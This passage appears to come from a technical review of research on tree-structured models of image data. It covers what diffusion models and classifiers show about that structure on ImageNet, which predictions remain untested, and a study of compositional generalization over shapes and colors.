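Assuming a fixed tree is as questionable for photographs here as it was in classification. Sclocchi and colleagues note that an earlier decomposition of images into wavelet coefficients did not have a tree structure, although a different choice of features might. In their ImageNet experiment and that of Favero and colleagues, the layers of a trained classifier stand in for the levels of the tree, so part of the order they observed could come from the classifier. The block measurement avoids this problem because it compares patches within a single layer.

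Researchers have checked only qualitative predictions on photographs: an abrupt change of class, the survival of low-level features, a peak in the size of the blocks, and the order of learning. They have not tested the formulas for the threshold or the number of examples, which require values of v, m and s that nobody can determine from a photograph. It is also unknown whether trained U-Nets carry out belief propagation. Mei suggests looking for its steps inside pretrained networks.

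Artificial images with known features allow more direct tests. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes diffusion models trained on some of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colors and tested on generating the rest. Training on more combinations helped more than training on more images of each. Favero and colleagues assume that training examples are drawn at random from the whole grammar, so their sample counts do not separate these two effects.
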